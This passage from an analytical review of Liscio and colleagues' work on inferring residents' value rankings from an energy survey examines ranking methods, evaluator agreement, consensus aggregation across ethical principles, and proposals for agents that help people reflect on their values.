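Leadership rises from fourth to third and cooperation falls from second to fourth. The combined method gives the same result here because there is no second justification to compare and nothing to break the new tie at the top. Method M would put leadership first and leave the other four values tied.

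In the example, leadership moved up only because competing values lost points, while its own score stayed at 60. This reflects a limitation of MC and MO, which can change a 1 in the matrix to a 0 but cannot change a 0 to a 1. If a participant supports energy storage because of cooperation, but the matrix has a 0 for that pair, cooperation still gets none of the points given to storage. The published pseudocode for MC also omits a check that the higher-ranked value is really unmentioned. Followed literally, it would remove cost-effectiveness from an option even if the participant had named it alongside leadership.

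### How well the rankings matched human judgment

To test the methods, two evaluators who knew the survey read participants' choices and justifications and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. They could also call the values equal or say they did not know. Dropping the "do not know" answers left 766 of their 1,047 judgments. The evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both had judged, a kappa of 0.247, and the main result is based on those 122.

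| Method | Matches on the 122 agreed comparisons |
|---|---|
| Combined | 71.3% |
| M (justifications alone) | 68.9% |
| MC | 59.8% |
| TB | 44.3% |
| C (choices alone) | 27.0% |
| MO | 22.1% |

The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. That ratio is high largely because the baseline is weak. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in the matrix for every option, so under method C it scores 100 and comes first or joint first however a participant divides the points. The matrix also ignores large differences in relevance. For option 4, annotators found nature and landscape in 269 justifications and cost-effectiveness in 85, yet both count as 1. A matrix with graded weights might have made choices look considerably more informative.

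The selection of pairs widened the gap further. The researchers drew the pairs from cases where the methods disagreed, which is efficient for telling methods apart but leaves out comparisons where choices and justifications give the same answer. On these pairs, method C did worse than picking at random among the three possible answers, which would be right a third of the time. The ratio also varied by evaluator, at about 2.7 for the first and 1.7 for the second, based on the percentages Liscio reports. In the 2022 version of the study, Siebert and colleagues had reported a ratio of 3.31. Their matrix marked cooperation as relevant to option 4, although only 17 justifications named it, fewer than the required 20.

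More seriously, the researchers did not consult the participants. The evaluators inferred each person's values partly from the justifications, which gave an advantage to a method that prioritises justifications. Their agreement with the method shows that its rankings somewhat resemble an outside reader's, but not whether the residents would recognise themselves in them. Liscio and colleagues propose to address this by asking participants for feedback directly.

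The results also give little reason to combine the two sources. The gap between the combined method and justifications alone is three comparisons out of 122, and the researchers chose the order of the combined steps after seeing which order scored better. Yet the municipality would get a different ranking from each method. On average, justifications alone put leadership first, while the combined method put it fourth, behind cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and self-determination, although the difference between leadership and self-determination was not significant.

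Combining points and justifications could still be useful for people who write little. Justifications alone cannot be used to rank values for the 500 participants who wrote none. The combined method can rank their values, but it uses only their points, so it puts cost-effectiveness first or joint first for every one of them.

All these figures rely on values that people marked in the text. When the labels came from the Dutch classifier instead, the combined rankings differed from those based on human labels by 1.88 on average. On this scale, reversing one pair of values counts as 2 and reversing the whole ranking counts as 20. The difference is small, but the classifier was trained on the same justifications, so the errors would probably be larger in a new survey.

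## Having people check, discuss and combine the results

A classifier can only find values that people have put into words, and a ranking computed from points can only reflect the options on offer. These limits add to Liscio and colleagues' doubts about purely computational methods. They also point out that many people can say what matters to them only when they face a concrete decision, that new values can emerge along the way, and that rankings change over time. The 2023 proposal therefore treats value inference as a task for hybrid intelligence, in which human and machine judgment make up for each other's weaknesses. Software processes thousands of votes and justifications, and people say whether its interpretation is right.

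The argument gives good reason to think that behavioural data are incomplete. But the 2023 paper has no data on whether people can supply what is missing when an agent asks them.

### Self-reflection and deliberation

One of the two remedies Liscio and colleagues propose is self-reflection, in which an agent shows a person what it has inferred about their values and asks about something specific, such as why they voted for a particular proposal. They contrast this with the general, hypothetical questions in a value questionnaire. Self-reflection still relies on asking people, so Haidt's objection that people find reasons for their choices afterwards also applies.

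In deliberation, people discover what they value by discussing a decision with others who rank values differently. Online discussions without a moderator are often polarised and leave some people out. Human moderators improve these discussions, but large ones would need a great many moderators. Liscio and colleagues therefore suggest software moderators that would add targeted comments to get participants to respond to each other. Liscio's experiments do not test whether such discussions make inferred rankings more accurate. In 2024 Liscio planned to study conversations on a platform where residents of The Hague discuss municipal issues.

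The 2023 paper illustrates both remedies with an invented participant, Amber, who joins an online discussion about Covid-19 rules. Software infers her ranking of values from her behaviour on the platform, and this ranking differs noticeably from society's combined ranking. Her agent looks for the reason. The list of values may lack something she cares about, which would be a problem with identification. The software may have inferred the wrong ranking from her behaviour, which would be a problem with estimation. Or Amber may deny that she differs from society, which would mean rechecking how the software combined everyone's rankings.

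The agent can ask Amber for more justifications or show her which values it found in her arguments. She and her agent can then raise the matter with other participants and their agents. Together they might add a value to the list, adapt the language model to a minority language, or choose an aggregation method that gives outliers more weight. Liscio and colleagues want the people affected to take part in such changes. Amber keeps her own ranking even if it still differs from society's at the end.

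In this version, Amber's agent starts asking questions because she differs from society. Errors in rankings that look ordinary would go unnoticed, and only people with unusual views would face pressure to reconsider. Liscio's thesis removes this weakness by having the agent check every participant's ranking and letting Amber object to any part of her own.

### Preferences formed on the spot

The first proposition Liscio had to defend alongside his thesis is "Value preferences are constructed at the time of the decision-making." Both versions of the example suggest that Amber already has a ranking, which the agent can get right or wrong, but if the proposition is true, she may have no settled ranking of freedom and safety until a question makes her work one out. The agent's question would then help shape the preference it is supposed to measure, and a different question might have led to a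 different ranking.

Liscio partly acknowledges this. He notes in a thesis caption that interacting with agents affects people's behaviour, which then feeds back into the inference. In their 2025 journal article, Liscio and colleagues cite a study of people with chronic conditions as evidence that reflection can change perspectives, but they also recommend value preferences as a guide for long-term policy because these tend to be stable over time. Both claims can be true if people have stable general priorities and work out how to apply them only when a new case arises. An agent would then need to distinguish whether it was recording a general priority or a judgement about how to apply one.

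Another of Liscio's propositions is that an AI system's recommendation becomes more persuasive when it comes with an explanation based on values. This adds to the difficulty, because the 2023 paper proposes that agents give such explanations so that people can check the results. If these explanations also persuade, Amber may accept a ranking because the agent presented it well, and her agreement would be weak evidence that the ranking was right. Researchers could test for this by giving similar people differently worded prompts, or by asking the same people again weeks later without the agent.

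### An experiment on whom to ask

Liscio and colleagues tested one part of this process, choosing whom to ask first. Consulting everyone in a large survey takes time, and the extra effort may put people off. Their system therefore ranks each person's values twice, once from their choices alone and once from their justifications alone, and starts with the people whose two rankings differ most. The system may have misread a justification, which the participant can correct. Or the participant's choices and justifications may really conflict, in which case the system can invite them to reflect and change either.

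The system measures the conflict with the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |x_C(j,k) − x_M(j,k)|

Here x_C describes the ranking from choices and x_M the ranking from justifications. Each x(j,k) is 1 if the ranking puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they are tied. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance if the rankings order them oppositely, 1 if only one ranking ties them, and 0 if the rankings agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the maximum distance is 20.

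In the earlier ranking example, the participant's points put cost-effectiveness first, followed by cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, and self-determination. The participant's only justification named leadership, so the ranking from justifications puts leadership first and leaves the other four tied.

| Pairs of values | Ranking from choices | Ranking from justifications | Added distance |
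|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and each of the three values above it | Leadership lower | Leadership higher | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Leadership and self-determination | Leadership higher | Leadership higher | 0 |
| The six pairs among the other four values | Ordered | Tied | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Total | | | 12 |

Only half of this distance reflects a conflict over leadership, and the other half comes from ties, because the participant wrote a single short justification. If that justification had named cost-effectiveness, which would have fully agreed with the points, the distance would still have been 6. If it had named none of the five values, the distance would have been 10, which is above the average of 8.0 that Liscio and colleagues found in the survey. The measure therefore tends to select people who wrote little, and the participants it selected had written fewer justifications than average.

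The researchers simulated the consultation using the energy survey. They first trained the Dutch classifier on labelled texts from 10% of the available participants. At each step the system picked 39 more people, about 5%. The researchers then added the correct labels for those people's texts and retrained the classifier. They compared this method with picking 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the texts the classifier is least sure how to label.

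The new strategy did no better than either alternative. All three came close to the classifier's full-data score after using about 30% of the texts, and the estimated rankings improved at a similar pace. Liscio and colleagues suggest that accurate labels matter more for the rankings than the choice of participants, and that large distances may be too common in this survey to be informative. Ties can add many points to a distance, which supports the second explanation, so counting only reversed pairs might work better.

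No participant answered a question in the experiment. It used the labels that annotators had already given the texts as the correct answers, so it tested a way to choose training data. It did not test whether people can spot errors in their own inferred rankings, or whether reflection would change those rankings. Reducing the number of labels needed also matters less now that language models can look for values without labelled examples. Choosing whom to consult would still be useful, because participants' time is limited.

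### Combining rankings that disagree

Even if a municipality had an accurate ranking of each resident's values, it would have to combine the rankings before it could set a common policy. Suppose three people score the importance of a value at 2, 3 and 10. The municipality could choose the score with the smallest total distance from all three, which is 3. The total is then 8, but the third person is 7 points away. It could instead make the largest distance as small as possible by choosing 6. Nobody is then more than 4 points away, but the total rises to 11. Liscio calls the consensus at 3 utilitarian because it follows the majority, and the consensus at 6 egalitarian because it does the most for the person who is worst off.

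The egalitarian option rewards exaggeration. If the third person's true score was 7, an honest answer would have produced a consensus of 4.5. Reporting 10 instead moved it to 6, closer to what that person wanted. The utilitarian consensus is 3 in both cases. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can significantly change an egalitarian result, so a rule meant to protect minorities may also be the easiest to manipulate. They call for ways to encourage honest reporting and for measurements of how much dishonesty each step can withstand.

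Roger Lera-Leri, a co-author of the 2023 paper, developed a method with other colleagues that covers both options and everything in between. It looks for the consensus that minimises this quantity:

U_p = [Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|ᵖ]^(1/p)

Rᵢ[j] is the position of value j in person i's ranking, and R_S[j] is its position in the consensus. The exponent p sets how heavily large disagreements count. In the example, p = 1 gives the utilitarian score of 3 and p = 2 gives the average, 5. As p grows, the largest disagreement dominates, and an infinite p gives the egalitarian score of 6.

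Lera-Leri, Liscio and others applied this method to the rankings that the combined method had estimated from the energy survey, and Liscio's thesis reports the results. In the table, position 1 is the top and position 5 the bottom.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
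| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

For every p tested from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness comes first and nature and landscape second, while the thesis treats the tiny differences among the other three values as ties. The egalitarian result ties all five values, so a municipality would learn very little from it. If one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, its egalitarian position has to be 3, so almost any large, varied population would produce the same tie. One more extreme answer would then change nothing, so exaggeration is a greater danger in small groups or in groups whose members mostly agree.

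Liscio presents the method as a way for policy makers to see the effect of choosing one ethical principle over another. Around p = 3, the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results. This midpoint depends on the data, so it has to be calculated separately for each survey. In the energy survey, how individual rankings were estimated mattered more than the choice of p between 2 and 10. Leadership came first on average when the rankings were estimated from justifications alone, but here it is level with the two lowest values.

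### More than one consensus

If three people score a value at 2, 3 and 10, the egalitarian score is 6, which is not close to anyone's view. Liscio and colleagues therefore call for several consensuses when people fall into distinct groups. They also suggest computing results under several ethical principles, since people may disagree about the principle too.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds such groups. Each simulated agent compares pairs of action sequences, indicating which sequence serves each value better and which it prefers overall. The algorithm uses these comparisons to learn a shared measure of how well actions serve each value, along with a set of weights for each group. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best fit its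 preferences, adjusts the weights and repeats both steps.

In a simulated fire rescue, 15 agents with five different value systems weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The group weights matched 96.8% of the agents' preferences on average, compared with 92.2% for an earlier algorithm. The new algorithm found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 value systems, it found four to six groups and matched 90.8% of preferences, compared with 89.0% for the earlier algorithm. The simulated agents' preferences followed the weighted sums the algorithm assumes, but people's preferences may not. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also say that real applications would need to ask fewer questions.

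Their algorithm relies on people nearly agreeing about what each value means, which they may not do in politics. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, give the example of two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A combined ranking would also put security first, yet the policy based on it might satisfy neither person. They note that Lera-Leri's method can combine people's interpretations of values as well as their rankings, but that its formal properties have not been studied. They suggest that a future method could choose the consensus whose decisions come closest to those that each person's own values would support. This seems better suited to a municipality, since residents have to live with its decisions.

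### Consent, dissent and when to stop

A combined ranking also needs legitimacy if it is to guide policy. Liscio and colleagues hold that people must consent to the inference and have explicit channels for challenging its results. They draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin for a broader idea of consent, which depends on whether an action fits a person's values as well as on whether the person gave permission. Value inference could help determine whether an action fits. But the software's account of someone's values would then be part of the test of whether their consent was sound, which makes the channels for dissent more important.

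People can only challenge a result they understand. Liscio and colleagues want agents to explain each step through dialogue, because users find a single explanation insufficient. They also want agents to give explanations that people can act on. For example, if Amber sees that the software labelled a complaint about closed schools as a demand for freedom, she can correct that label.

Someone also has to decide when the results are good enough to use. Liscio and colleagues compare this to saturation in qualitative research, when new material stops adding anything. They would consider whether people approve of each step, how much time and effort the process takes, and whether the results have stopped changing, but they set no threshold. Stable results are hard to interpret if agents help to form preferences, since people may have adopted an agent's suggestion or grown tired of answering.

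Liscio also raises a privacy concern in the thesis. An authoritarian government could look for members of a repressed minority by searching for people whose value preferences differ from what it expects. The 2023 version of the Amber example relies on a similar comparison, although for a benign purpose. As one safeguard, Liscio suggests a rule that each person's ranking stay with their own agent, so that authorities receive only combined rankings.

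### From surveys to conversations

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people described how they would like to influence an AI system themselves. Anne Arzberger of TU Delft led the study, and Liscio worked on its design, data collection and analysis. The 12 participants came from the researchers' academic networks and used language models as research assistants. For two weeks they kept diaries of the models' responses that did not fit the situation. They then each joined one of four roughly three-hour workshops, where they discussed which values were at stake and sketched tools that would give them more influence.

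Most of the problems were concrete failures. One participant asked for publications about movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Others found invented sources or solutions that the model wrongly presented as reliable. Participants rarely named values at first, but in discussion they connected these failures to research integrity, reliability, sustainability and care for others. This supports Liscio's claim that values become visible in concrete situations. Participants often struggled to link a bad response to a value even with researchers guiding them, which suggests that reflection takes considerable help, and a brief question from an agent would offer much less support than the researchers did.

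Participants wanted to adjust the model's behaviour and to understand how it interpreted their requests. Some also wanted to decide when not to use it, or to share responsibility for its use with others. The Amber example leaves out the option of not engaging, since the agent starts the process and Amber cooperates. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that taking part should be optional. They also criticise methods that leave users passive, with values "inferred indirectly from behavioural traces", which fits the first stage of Amber's case well. The sample was small and academic, and participants imagined new tools without trying a working one.

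Liscio's chatbot project, which won its grant in July 2026, has no results yet, but it is meant to involve working systems and real users. According to VU Amsterdam, it builds on a prototype that he and an interaction designer made to explore how people could reflect on their values through a chatbot, and it aims to keep users in control.

The planned applications are voting advice and lifestyle coaching for people with diabetes. A coach has to balance a patient's health against independence and daily routines, and the patient can object to unsuitable advice over weeks of use. Voters have fewer chances to correct the advice they get. If people form their preferences as they decide, a chatbot meant to inform voters could change how they vote by asking about safety rather than autonomy shortly before an election.
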